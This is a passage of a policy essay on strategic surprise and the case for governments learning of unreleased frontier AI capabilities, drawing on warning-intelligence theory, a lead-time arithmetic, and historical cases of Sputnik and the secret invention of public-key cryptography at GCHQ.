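# Strategic surprise and the national security case for knowing unreleased AI capabilities

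## The argument for early knowledge and the theory of warning behind it

Strategic surprise is an unexpected development that overturns the assumptions behind a state's plans and forces a major response. Historians and political scientists have studied it since the Second World War, mostly through surprise attacks such as the Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and intelligence services have built a doctrine of warning around it. In the 2020s the problem took on a new form. A few private companies now train frontier models, which are AI models at or near the best general capability of their time. Some of their abilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping to design toxins, bear directly on defence, cyber security and biosecurity. A company's staff may work with an unreleased model for weeks or months before anyone outside learns what it can do.

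The policy argument is that states cannot prepare for AI capabilities they do not know exist, so they should learn of them before release. The full argument has five premises.

1. Capabilities that matter decisively to a state's security can appear first in a private laboratory.
2. People outside the laboratory, officials included, cannot see them while the model stays unreleased.
3. Defence takes time. Someone has to patch the software, replace the encryption or make the vaccine.
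4. The channels that governments already have tell them too late.
5. Governments that learned earlier would put the time to use.

The conclusion needs all five. If governments would sit on the knowledge, for example, then learning earlier changes very little.

Spending helps explain why private laboratories can get there first. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) compare private American investment in AI, which was more than $100 billion in 2024, with the roughly $140 billion that the US Defense Department was to spend on research, development and testing in 2025. They think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Condoleezza Rice, who was US national security adviser on 11 September 2001 and now directs the Hoover Institution at Stanford, said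 she had never before seen the most powerful tools arise outside government, and that "the government doesn't really even have the capacity to test them" (*New Stanford lab asks, what could catch us off guard?*, Stanford University, July 2026). Taken literally, that is an overstatement, since the US Commerce Department has a body that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has its AI Security Institute. It would be fairer to criticize how much these bodies get to see, and how early.

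Pruet and colleagues list it as an open question whether AI will make significant discoveries inside a datacentre with little for outsiders to observe. If it does, they expect the traditional signs of an approaching threat to lose much of their value. Satellites can photograph the test ranges and factories that a missile programme needs, but they can't distinguish a datacentre in the middle of a breakthrough from any other.

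The time needed for defence is easier to document. Peter Shor published an algorithm for breaking common forms of encryption on a quantum computer in 1994, and the US standards institute set up a competition to find replacements about two decades later. Pruet and colleagues add that organisations would have needed many years to adopt even trusted replacements. The remaining two premises, that channels deliver information late and that governments act on it, are harder to settle by general argument, and the older literature on warning gives reason to doubt the second.

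### From training to release

A model passes through several stages before the public sees it. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text and other data and adjusts its numerical settings, called weights, until it predicts that data well. In further training, the model practises scored tasks and learns to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer saves and tests intermediate versions along the way. Towards the end, and sometimes much earlier, staff begin using the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor, while safety teams test it for dangerous abilities. The developer may then give trusted partners outside the company access before the public. Finally, the developer releases the model, either as an online service or by publishing the weights, which anyone can then copy, run and alter. The stages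 overlap, and some models are never released.

A capability does not appear on any single day in this sequence. Pruet and colleagues point out that a model that reasons at length before it answers can, with enough computing power, do many tasks that it fails at low effort. A developer that tests with little computing power may therefore not know what its model can do, and under any scheme of early notice, a company can report only what it has found.

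How a government learns about a model also matters. In a briefing, company staff tell officials what they have seen. Briefings are quick and can happen at any stage, but officials depend on the company's choice of tests and words, and may leave with nothing they can check. A report puts the results in writing, so that several agencies can read it, compare it with the last one and hold the company to it later. A law can require a report, but the tests are still the company's own. Pre-release access lets a government run and test the model itself, with questions of its own choosing, including secret ones that no company could ask. Access comes in degrees, and a tester who uses the ordinary product, with its refusals switched on, learns less than one who gets a version without them. Access is also the most expensive of the three routes, since the government needs secure places to work and people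 skilled enough to get the most out of a model. All three add to government visibility, meaning what a government knows about a model's capabilities, but what a minister learns in a half-hour briefing is quite different from what a testing team learns in a month.

### What makes a surprise strategic

Maria Langan Riekhof, a former senior US intelligence official, and Herb Lin, a scholar of cyber policy, make the fullest recent attempt to define the problem in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper of May 2026. They call a development a strategic technological surprise if it unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. They look at who causes the surprise, who suffers it, how deep the disruption goes and what response it calls for. The surprised party has to be a decision-maker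 responsible for policy. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 counts because it surprised policymakers, although it startled few AI researchers.

Under their test of response, a dangerous development becomes less strategic, by definition, if a government dismisses it. They partly acknowledge this odd result when they call the strategic label "somewhat discretionary". When judging whether early knowledge helps, it is safer to ask what response the development warranted than what response it got.

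Older writing on surprise assumed that someone meant to catch the victim off guard. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that a technology can be so transformative that its impact matters more than the actors involved, and that disruption can come without anyone intending it. A company that trains a model to write better software, and finds that the model can also break into systems, fits that description.

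They sort technological surprises into six categories along the life of a technology. They did not draw these up with unreleased models in mind, and how much an early look at a model would help in each is a separate judgement:

| Category | Example in Langan Riekhof and Lin | Likely value of seeing an unreleased model early |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence of revolutionary science or technology | Penicillin, discovered in 1928 and in wide medical use in the 1940s | High, if the breakthrough happens in the model or with its help |
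| Timing of an innovation | The first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949, years ahead of US estimates | High |
| Unintended and novel applications | Hobby drones that spot for artillery and drop munitions in Ukraine | Moderate: testers find only the uses they think to try |
| Unexpected diffusion and adoption | Smartphones as bank and identity card in poorer countries | Low |
| Long-term secondary implications | The printing press; asbestos | Very low |
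| Compounding and cascading effects | The internet, once personal computers and smartphones had spread | Very low |

So the argument for early knowledge applies to the first items on the list, where someone already has a capability that others don't know about. It doesn't cover slow social consequences, however large they turn out to be.

Langan Riekhof and Lin also give reason to doubt that outsiders know so little. They think the mere emergence of a technology is less likely to cause surprise today, because innovation is so open that papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning. The difficulty, in their view, is sorting through it. The Hoover Institution, summarizing their paper, attributes the usual failure to institutions' limited capacity to absorb warnings that are already public. This argument is persuasive for most technology, but it fits an unreleased frontier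 model badly because the developer can hold back the model, its test results and the methods behind it all at once.

*Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a National Academies study for the US Army, uses an older Defense Intelligence Agency list of four types of surprise: a major breakthrough, the revelation of another party's secret advances, progress faster than anyone expected, and the inventive use of existing means. An unreleased AI model fits the second type. The study's example of a secret advance is the Bombe, a machine that helped Britain read German messages enciphered with Enigma and whose existence Britain kept secret until the mid-1970s. According to the study, a secret advance can come as a surprise even if the underlying technology is not new, because nobody expected that someone had built it.

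### Signals, capabilities and disbelief

The modern study of surprise begins with Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Before the attack, American codebreakers could read secret Japanese messages, and Washington could predict many of Japan's diplomatic moves. Wohlstetter explained why the attack still came as a surprise by distinguishing signals, the evidence that points to the real danger, from noise, the mass of evidence that points elsewhere or nowhere. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, some intelligence marked Pearl Harbor as a possible target, but other intelligence suggested Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made the Americans less vigilant, and their planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

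The signals stand out now because everyone knows what happened next. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the danger lay in "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials watch for the few threats they find familiar. Rice described the same failure sixty years later, when she recalled that the agencies had picked up activity before the 2001 attacks but never imagined people flying airliners into buildings. An official who receives forty pages of test results on an unreleased model faces a similar problem. The decisive line may be there, among scores on chemistry exams and coding puzzles, but the official has to recognize it.

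Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US government for some thirty years, tried to develop a working method for this problem. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), the public version of a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s, she separates an indicator from an indication. An indicator is a step that an adversary should or may take before hostilities, which analysts put on a list of things to watch. An indication is evidence that such a step is under way, or anything else that gives some insight into what the adversary is likely to do, such as a call-up of reservists, a photograph, or even the absence of something. The list guards against Schelling's poverty of expectations because analysts write it before a crisis narrows their attention. Grabo also separates strategic warning, which comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures, from tactical warning, which a commander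 receives when the attack is already in motion.

Under an old military maxim, intelligence should judge only what the enemy can do, not what the enemy intends to do. Grabo accepts this for field commanders. In her account, the near disaster in Korea in November 1950 happened because the Allies advanced without regard for China's capability to intervene, presuming that China did not intend to. She does not accept the maxim for national leaders, who expect to hear what will happen as well as what could. She thinks intelligence for them should judge intentions in the light of capabilities, since a large build-up of force is often the best single sign of a plan to use it. She also thinks capabilities are hard to judge, as American analysts usually underestimated enemy build-ups and in the 1950s considerably overestimated Soviet missile forces.

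Michael Handel, a professor of naval strategy, added an argument about technology itself. The National Academies retell his example of chaff, the metal strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar. Germany tested a weapon of this kind during the Second World War, then cancelled the programme for fear that Britain would learn of it and copy it. Britain had the idea anyway and used it, and the Germans had no countermeasure ready. Handel concluded that rivals will develop any important weapon that science permits at about the same time, and that it is more prudent to assume "that the enemy knows as much as oneself." His example also counts against excessive secrecy after a discovery, because the Germans knew of the threat early and their efforts to keep it quiet helped leave them undefended.

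Of these writers, Richard Betts poses the most difficulty for the argument for early knowledge. In *Surprise Attack* he examined Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, and found that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings they get. He had already argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders and much less from analysts missing relevant data. He also argued that no reorganisation can prevent these failures, because evidence stays ambiguous and reforms decay. The Korean case supports his view. According to Grabo's chronology, American forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October 1950, and on 15 November an interagency committee gave what she considers substantial warning of a major intervention. The Chinese offensive came on 26 November. In the intervening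 month, nobody ordered the American advance to halt or prepared a defence.

Langan Riekhof and Lin list further reasons why warned leaders are still surprised. The warning may have come too early, the event may have seemed improbable, other matters may have been more urgent, or the possibility may not have suited their agenda. They want reviews of a surprise to cover the failure to prepare as well as the failure to warn, because looking only for missing intelligence spares policymakers from blame. One of the specialists whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed described the same problem in AI, saying, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." If that is right, officials may gain more from using an unreleased model for an afternoon than from reading any number of reports about it, and this argument for access has little to do with speed.

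### When the source is a company at home

These theorists wrote mainly about enemies, but much of what they found about governments that are surprised applies no matter who causes the surprise. Irrelevant information hides warning signs in a company's test results as it does in diplomatic cables, and a minister can disbelieve a laboratory's warning as easily as an attaché's.

The question of intent changes more, because a domestic company has no plan of attack to uncover, and the call-ups and troop trains on Grabo's lists have no counterpart inside it. The hostile intent lies with third parties, who may get a similar capability when the company releases its model, a thief takes the weights, or a rival builds its own. Analysts therefore need separate dates for when the company has the capability and when an enemy could use one like it. If, as Handel suggests, important inventions tend to occur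 to several parties at about the same time, an unreleased model at home is an indication, in something close to Grabo's sense, of what hostile actors may have before long. The field commander's rule carries over well for the same reason, since defenders can prepare against what such a model can do without first settling who would use it against them.

A state uses spies and satellites to learn about a foreign army. It can learn about a domestic company's AI more easily, by asking the company, paying it or passing a law, but the company's legal rights and trade secrets make collection harder in other ways. Deliberate deception is less of a worry than ordinary commercial interest, which may lead a firm to overstate a model's capabilities to investors and understate them to regulators.

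Responding to a warning can also change how its source behaves. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), a short guide for students, Grabo cautions that a large mobilisation may deter an attack but may also provoke the strike it was meant to prevent. A company that expects every alarming result to delay its product has a similar but milder incentive to test less, or later. However, a government can ask a company to wait, and companies sometimes agree, whereas enemies seldom do.

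### Lead time, response time and the shortfall

A little arithmetic makes the argument about time precise. Let K be the day on which the government learns of a capability, and H the day on which hostile actors could use one like it. The lead time is the gap between them, H − K. Let R be the response time, the number of days that defenders need to prepare. The shortfall is the part of the response time that the lead time does not cover:

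shortfall = max(0, R − (H − K))

The "max" only prevents the answer from falling below zero, since defenders who finish early are not exposed at all.

In an invented example, a model gains a dangerous ability on day 0, hostile actors could have it by day 200, and defenders need 150 days to prepare. If the government learns of the ability on day 60, it has 140 days of lead time and defenders fall 10 days short. If it learns on day 10, it has 190 days and there is no shortfall. If defence instead takes 900 days, because it means replacing equipment across a whole industry, learning on day 60 leaves a shortfall of 760 days and learning on day 10 leaves one of 710 days.

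| Response time R | Government learns on day 60 | Government learns on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 10 days exposed | 0 days exposed |
| 900 days | 760 days exposed | 710 days exposed |

Each day of earlier knowledge reduces the shortfall by one day until it reaches zero, after which learning earlier adds nothing. The latest day on which the government can learn and still be safe is the day of hostile use minus the response time, or H − R. With a response time of 150 days, that is day 50. With 900 days, it is day −700, almost two years before the capability existed, so no briefing, report or test could have come soon enough. The only remedies then are to start defending before there is a specific threat, shorten the response or delay hostile use. Early knowledge therefore helps most when the response time is close to the lead time. It does little for very slow defences and may be unnecessary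 for very fast ones.

The formula assumes that defenders start work on the day the government learns, but the leaders Betts describes delay. Any delay before the decision to act must be added to the response time. In the invented example, a government that learns on day 10 but waits 60 days to act is exposed for 20 days, while one that learns on day 60 and acts at once is exposed for 10.

The arithmetic also leaves out several other factors. The date of hostile use can only be guessed within a range, and government action may change it. A leak from a briefing brings it closer, while a delayed release or better security at the laboratory may push it back. Defenders also respond at different speeds, so a browser may be safe within days while hospital equipment stays open to attack for years. The shortfall is measured in days and doesn't account for the amount of damage. For encryption, the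 harm can extend to messages sent before the day of hostile use, because an adversary can intercept and store them now and read them once the means exist.

A scale from zero to several hundred days is a better measure of warning than a verdict of success or failure. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues for such a spectrum in judging whether a warning worked.

### Acting on a probability

A government that learns of a capability can seldom be certain that harm will follow. Forecasters and decision analysts use the cost-loss rule for such cases. Under this rule, a government should act when the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss that action would avoid, exceeds the cost of acting. If an emergency programme of software repairs cost $20 million and would avert a loss of $1 billion, to use invented figures, it would be worth carrying out at any probability above 2%.

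Grabo made the same argument without the algebra. She wrote that some dangers are so disastrous that even a low probability calls for action, and that the navy would probably have dispersed the fleet if it had been given even a 10% estimate of an attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) formally modeled an analyst's choice between alerting a leader now and waiting for more evidence, and applied the model to the same attack. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misread. Any particular attack was fairly unlikely, but the consequences were grave enough that this kind of reasoning might have helped those in charge.

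The rule counts only the damage that acting would avoid. In the earlier example of a defence that takes 900 days, the $20 million might buy only fifty days' earlier notice, on day 10 instead of day 60. If the $1 billion of damage would spread evenly over the 760 days of exposure, those fifty days would avert about $66 million of it, and the probability at which acting pays would rise from 2% to about 30%. However terrible the threat, an expensive system of early notice is justified only if the notice changes the outcome.

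Low thresholds also produce false alarms, even when everyone reasons correctly. If a government acts whenever the probability reaches 2%, nothing will happen in 49 out of 50 cases that just meet that threshold. Each false alarm makes the next one less credible. Grabo gives the example of the winter of 1939–40, when Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings that reached the Dutch were accurate when sent, but by the time the attack came on 10 May 1940, French and Dutch commanders had stopped believing them and did not alert their forces. For this reason, she rejects the idea that a warning service should always present the worst case. A government deciding whether to act on a warning should count the possible loss of credibility as a reason against acting.

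AI has plenty of this kind of noise. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. A government's own tests have an advantage over a briefing here, because testers can check an alarming claim before anyone spends money or risks their credibility on it.

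Waiting for certainty does not work either. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes a planning session in which officers tried to define an unmistakable sign of coming war and were still arguing after ninety minutes. In both of its case studies, Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, the search for certainty used up time that the defenders needed.

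How often early knowledge of a private capability would have paid for itself is something that only actual episodes can show. Four questions get at it in each case:

1. Who had the capability first? The argument requires a private laboratory, or at least someone other than the government that needed to know.
2. When did the government learn of it, and through which channel? A satellite photograph, a newspaper, a company briefing and a government test can put that day months or years apart.
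3. How much time did that leave before hostile actors could use something similar, and how much did defenders need?
4. What did the government do with the time?

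## Sputnik and the founding of ARPA, 1955–1958

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Sputnik 1 was a metal sphere slightly larger than a basketball that circled the Earth every 100 minutes and transmitted a steady beep. Many Americans took it as proof that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in science and would soon be able to hit their cities with nuclear missiles. The American government had had more than two years' notice, but the press almost immediately blamed the CIA for giving no warning. Sputnik is still a standard example of technological surprise, and ARPA, the research agency that the government founded in response, is the usual model for preventing another.

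### The warning record

*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), a study for the CIA's own journal, gives the fullest account of what officials knew and concludes that there was no intelligence failure. Ryan was a CIA analyst and Keeley a member of the agency's history staff (Code and Dagger, *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, 2017), so they were not neutral, but they quote the documents at length and include some that embarrass the CIA.

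The satellite plans were public. In October 1954 an international council of scientific unions called for satellite launches during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme running from July 1957 to December 1958. A few weeks earlier Richard Bissell, an aide to the CIA's director, had advised that a small satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years, that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally capable of launching one, and that the United States should go first for prestige. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik three years and ten days after his memo. In May 1955 the National Security Council, where the president and senior officials settle defence and foreign policy, adopted a satellite policy, NSC 5520, which acknowledged that the first nation to succeed would gain considerable prestige. The White House announced plans for an American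 satellite that July, and the Soviet government announced its own soon afterwards.

Ryan and Keeley trace how the CIA's estimates changed over the next two years:

| Date | When CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union could launch |
|---|---|
| December 1955 | By 1958, with a simple satellite |
| January 1956 | Late 1956 or early 1957, if it spared no cost or effort |
| October 1956 | Early 1957 |
| March 1957 | Some time in 1957 |
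| July 1957 | Too little evidence to put a probability on any date |

As the last row shows, analysts had a good idea of what the Soviet Union could do but a poor one of when it would act. In April 1957 they saw signs of a coming launch but couldn't tell whether it would be a satellite or a long-range missile. They had expected the satellite to launch from the test range at Kapustin Yar, partly because of a Soviet delegate's remark about American radar, but it launched from Tyuratam. Soviet scientists talked freely, but their statements conflicted. One told a colleague in the summer of 1957 that the launch would come in September or October, while another said in Washington, days before Sputnik flew, that the satellite was still being tested. Analysts faced the noise Wohlstetter described even though the Soviet Union was hiding rather little.

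Eloise Page, a CIA officer in a scientific intelligence unit, recalled years later that by May 1957 she and her colleagues knew Sputnik would be launched between 20 September and 4 October. Colonel Jack White, who headed the committee that could have told policymakers, refused to circulate the information because it came from the Soviets and he believed nothing they said in public. Page bet him a case of champagne and won. Ryan and Keeley could find no report of this kind from before July, so she may have misremembered the month. If the rest of her story is right, White stopped the warning before it reached political leaders, out of the same disbelief that Betts finds among those leaders.

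### Who was surprised

Sputnik did not surprise President Eisenhower. Six days after the launch, CIA director Allen Dulles told the National Security Council (1957) that it had come as no surprise. According to the minutes, he added that the agencies had estimated the previous November that a launch was possible any time after November 1957. That would make Sputnik a month early, and it doesn't match the written estimates, so either Dulles or the note-taker probably made a mistake. In a 1958 review, the CIA recalled its pride at having said that the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957, but admitted that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite."

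The CIA did worse on missiles, which mattered more. When the Soviet Union announced in August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental missile, the agency's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny it to Congress. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Council in October that Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than American officials had believed. The rocket that launched Sputnik may therefore have surprised people with access to secrets more than the satellite did.

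About 26 months passed between the two governments' announcements and the launch of Sputnik, enough time for the United States to have launched first. But in the autumn of 1955 the administration chose the Navy's Vanguard project, which relied on a rocket with two stages still under development. It turned down an Army proposal to use the existing Redstone rocket and launch a satellite a year sooner. According to the National Archives, Wernher von Braun, who led the Army's programme, had already written that not being first would be a blow to American prestige. The Army was allowed to try after Sputnik, and it had a satellite in orbit by 31 January 1958, 119 days after the Soviet launch.

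Eisenhower made the slower choice because he wanted to keep military rocketry secret and on schedule. He also wanted a peaceful scientific satellite to establish that any country's spacecraft could fly over any other country, which would clear the way for reconnaissance satellites. Quarles told the Council that the Soviets had been very helpful in establishing this, because Sputnik had flown over practically every nation and nobody had protested.

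So there was no shortfall that earlier knowledge could have reduced. Herbert Scoville, who ran the CIA's scientific intelligence, thought that the warnings had lacked hard facts and that better warnings might have moved policymakers. "We guessed right, but still did not succeed," he told trainees in 1961. Ryan and Keeley doubt that more detail would have changed the president's approach. Their view is more convincing, because several advisers had told Eisenhower that prestige was at stake and he had disagreed. He believed the intelligence warning but misjudged how the public would react when it came true. That mistake, if it was one, differs from the disbelief that Betts describes.

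The public and most of Congress knew much less. The CIA had told a few senior members about the satellite, but its records of eight briefings on Soviet missiles to two congressional committees in 1956 and 1957 contain no mention of a satellite estimate. According to DARPA's *Sputnik surprise*, Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, remembered a profound shock at the thought that another nation might surpass American technology. Photographs from U-2 spy planes gave Eisenhower grounds for calm, but he chose not to reveal them, and few believed him when he told reporters that he was not worried.

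Langan Riekhof and Lin count Sputnik as a strategic surprise because a country that Americans thought backward launched a satellite first. Their own definition requires the surprised party to be a decision-maker, and the president was hardly surprised. Sputnik therefore meets the definition only if Congress counts as a decision-maker, which seems reasonable, since Congress approves the funding. The same difficulty would arise if a company briefed a handful of officials on an unreleased model. The executive branch would be warned, but legislators, hospitals and power companies would be as unprepared as before.

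### From space agency to surprise agency

At the October meeting, Arthur Larson, the head of the US Information Agency, asked whether the country had plans to achieve the next great breakthroughs first, such as a manned satellite or a flight to the Moon. Eisenhower answered that the country couldn't possibly set up research in areas it knew nothing about and try to outdo the Russians in each. He wanted everyone to stand by the existing satellite plan.

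Four months later Eisenhower had moved some way towards Larson's view. On 7 February 1958 Neil McElroy, the defense secretary, issued a directive establishing the Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA. DARPA's *ARPA is born* dates the agency's beginning to that directive. The armed services had fought the idea all winter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally declined to agree to it, and the Air Force told McElroy that he had no legal power to award research contracts himself. Eisenhower overruled them, arguing that some new weapons cut across all the services and so should not belong to any one of them.

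ARPA began by working on space, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests, according to *50 Years of Bridging the Gap* (Van Atta, 2008). It lost its space work within a year, when the civilian space programme moved to the new NASA and about half of ARPA's staff left for NASA or returned to the armed services. Its budget fell from about half a billion dollars in fiscal year 1959 to just over $200 million two years later. Herbert York, ARPA's first chief scientist, came to think the loss was fortunate, because the space projects would have left no room for later work, including the research that led to the internet.

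The agency, which added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA, has described its purpose in several ways. DARPA's *Strategic Vision*, a web page archived in 2009, states that the original mission was to prevent technological surprise and that creating it for adversaries was added later. DARPA (2015) referred to investments that "create or prevent strategic surprise." A more recent DARPA web page contradicts the 2009 account by stating that the mission has been to create surprise since 1958, but it also describes the agency as a commitment never again to face a strategic technical surprise. The agency's Department of Defense charter makes it responsible for technological superiority and does not mention surprise in the mission clause.

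### Learning what is possible by trying it

ARPA uses the same method to prevent surprise and to create it. A programme manager finds an idea that the services consider too risky or that none of them is responsible for. ARPA has no laboratories, so the manager pays researchers in universities and companies to attempt it. If they succeed, the United States has the capability first, and even if they fail, the government learns how hard the capability is to achieve and what someone else's version might look like. Under its missile defence programme, ARPA studied how to stop missiles and how missiles could get past defences. Its test-detection programme produced satellites that could spot nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, which supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

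ARPA's directors disagreed about whether its work prevented surprise. Robert Sproull, who ran the agency from 1963 to 1965, considered preventing surprise central to the job. His example of a surprise was the Soviet Union building a laser before Americans knew that lasers existed. His predecessor, Jack Ruina, called the idea of a surprise that changes the strategic balance "just madness," arguing that nobody suddenly reveals a finished weapon system. Eberhardt Rechtin, a later director, estimated that even a startling demonstration takes at least three years, and sometimes ten, to become an effective capability, time the other side uses to respond.

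Rechtin's estimate of lead time was plausible for rockets and submarines, since factories have to build them and crews have to train. It applies poorly to an AI model, which its developer can offer to millions of users on the day of release and which a thief can copy as a file. With AI, the time that Cold War defenders had to prepare after a demonstration may largely disappear, and defenders would then have to prepare before release.

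### A base camp for frontier AI

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (December 2024) proposed something close to ARPA's method for AI. They begin by asking what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models. Testing a company's product, even with its safeguards removed, answers only part of that question, because a hostile state could train a model of a different design on its own military or criminal data. They therefore want governments to develop some models specifically for their capacity to do harm, to understand the threat and prepare countermeasures. They compare this to vaccine research, in which scientists handle dangerous pathogens in high-security laboratories.

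Companies are unlikely to do such work unprompted, because it would probably be unprofitable and they lack secret intelligence about what adversaries are attempting. Zelikow and colleagues also expect the work to show which signs of a hostile programme intelligence services should look for. Grabo's lists of indicators were based on long experience of how armies mobilize, but nobody has comparable experience of how a state prepares an AI weapon.

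They propose a coalition because the talent, chips and data centres are spread across allied countries. It would grow out of the partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes, which have since become CAISI and the AI Security Institute. Their immediate goal is a defensive "base camp" that could assess the worst dangers and prompt countermeasures. They leave open whether governments should then pursue AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

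The obvious danger is that a government would create what it fears. A model built for attack would have no safeguards for a thief to remove, and a rival who heard of the programme could reasonably take it for a weapons project. Zelikow and colleagues call the work "fraught, humbling, and morally challenging" and want strict security rules for it. They don't show that the knowledge gained would outweigh the risk of theft, and that balance probably varies with the kind of model.

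Money is a harder constraint. In ARPA's early years, the government could pay for the most advanced work on missiles and satellites because it was the main customer for both. DARPA's budget for fiscal year 2024 was $4.122 billion across all its fields. Private American investment in AI that year was more than twenty times as large, according to the figure Pruet and colleagues give. Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect that public institutions will match private companies' capital, workforce and know-how. They expect these companies to do most of the work in partnership with governments. As a last resort, the president could claim chips and computing power under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards defence needs.

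State capability in AI is therefore a poor substitute for visibility into the companies, because it depends on that visibility. A government needs a frontier model to learn what an enemy could do with one, or to explore beyond the current frontier, and only the companies have such models. Zelikow and colleagues make a similar point when they call for continuing knowledge of, and access to, the most advanced models, so that governments can decide when to take extraordinary measures to secure them. A state should be able to build narrower systems itself, such as one trained only on virology, and a programme modelled on ARPA could use them to find things that no company would have looked for.

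Sputnik also differs from an unreleased model in that the Soviet Union wanted the world to know about it and announced its success within hours. The US government created ARPA after four months of public alarm, having created no new agency during three years of confidential warnings. A company that privately briefs officials about a model can give them the kind of notice Eisenhower had, but without the public pressure that moved his government to act.

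## Public-key cryptography and the intelligence agencies, 1970–1981

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. A British agency invented it several years before university researchers did, although people usually tell its history as one of brilliant outsiders getting ahead of the state. Western intelligence agencies kept the invention secret and were still surprised when the researchers rediscovered and published it. Unlike American officials before Sputnik, who had warning of another country's invention, these agencies had the invention themselves. The case is therefore a good test of the premise that governments with early knowledge put the time to use.

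### How public-key encryption works

In ordinary encryption, the sender and recipient use the same secret key, so someone has to deliver it beforehand. If every pair among 1,000 people wants its own key, someone must make, deliver and guard 499,500 keys. In public-key encryption, each person has two matching keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which its owner never shares, can decrypt it. The 1,000 people then need only 1,000 pairs of keys, and nobody has to deliver secret keys.

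The best-known method is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A toy version takes four steps:

1. Choose two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiply them to get n = 33.
2. Subtract one from each prime and multiply the results: 2 × 10 = 20.
3. Choose a public exponent that has no factor in common with 20, such as 3.
4. Find a private exponent that, multiplied by 3, leaves remainder 1 on division by 20. Since 3 × 7 = 21, the number 7 will do.

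The owner publishes 33 and 3 and keeps the rest secret, including 7. To send the message 2, someone raises it to the power 3, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 8. The owner then raises 8 to the power 7, which gives 2,097,152. This is 33 × 63,550 plus a remainder of 2, the original message. The method works because the two steps together raise the message to the power 21, and the 21st power of any whole number leaves the same remainder on division by 33 as the number itself.

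An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 8. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the 20 from step 2, and then easily find the private exponent. The inventors proposed using primes of a hundred digits or more. A computer can multiply two such primes in an instant, but in 1977 nobody knew a practical way to recover them from the product, and nobody had proved that no such way existed. RSA is secure only if factoring is hard, and the evidence that it is hard is that mathematicians have tried and failed to find a practical method.

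The keys also work in reverse, to produce a digital signature. The owner can raise 2 to the private power 7, which leaves 29, and publish both 2 and 29. Anyone can raise 29 to the public power 3, get 2 back, and conclude that only the holder of the private key could have produced the 29.

### Two discoveries

James Ellis worked for the branch of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that provided codes for the government and armed forces. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that managing secret keys was troublesome for the armed forces in the 1960s, but nobody looked for an alternative because it seemed obvious that none could exist. If the recipient started out knowing nothing that an interceptor didn't, the interceptor would seem to be able to read any message the recipient could.

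Ellis changed his mind after finding a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The recipient needed no key because they took part in the encryption. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether the same could be done with ordinary enciphered messages, and within minutes he had proved that it could in theory. His January 1970 report described the proof using look-up tables far too large for anyone to build.

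He left the practical version to better mathematicians. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks described what is essentially RSA, with n itself as the public exponent. With the toy number 33, Cocks's method also turns 2 into 8. Malcolm Williamson then found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Suppose both know the numbers 2 and 11. The first person secretly picks 3 and sends 2³, which is 8. The second secretly picks 4 and sends 5, the remainder when 2⁴ is divided by 11. The first then raises 5 to the power 3, and the second raises 8 to the power 4. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so 4 is their secret key, although neither of them sent it.

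Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle at Stanford, and then the three at MIT, knew nothing of this work. Ellis's account and its list of papers give the dates:

| Idea | In secret at GCHQ | In the open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A method based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
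| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, written up in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| A method based on the "knapsack" problem | Not found | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 |

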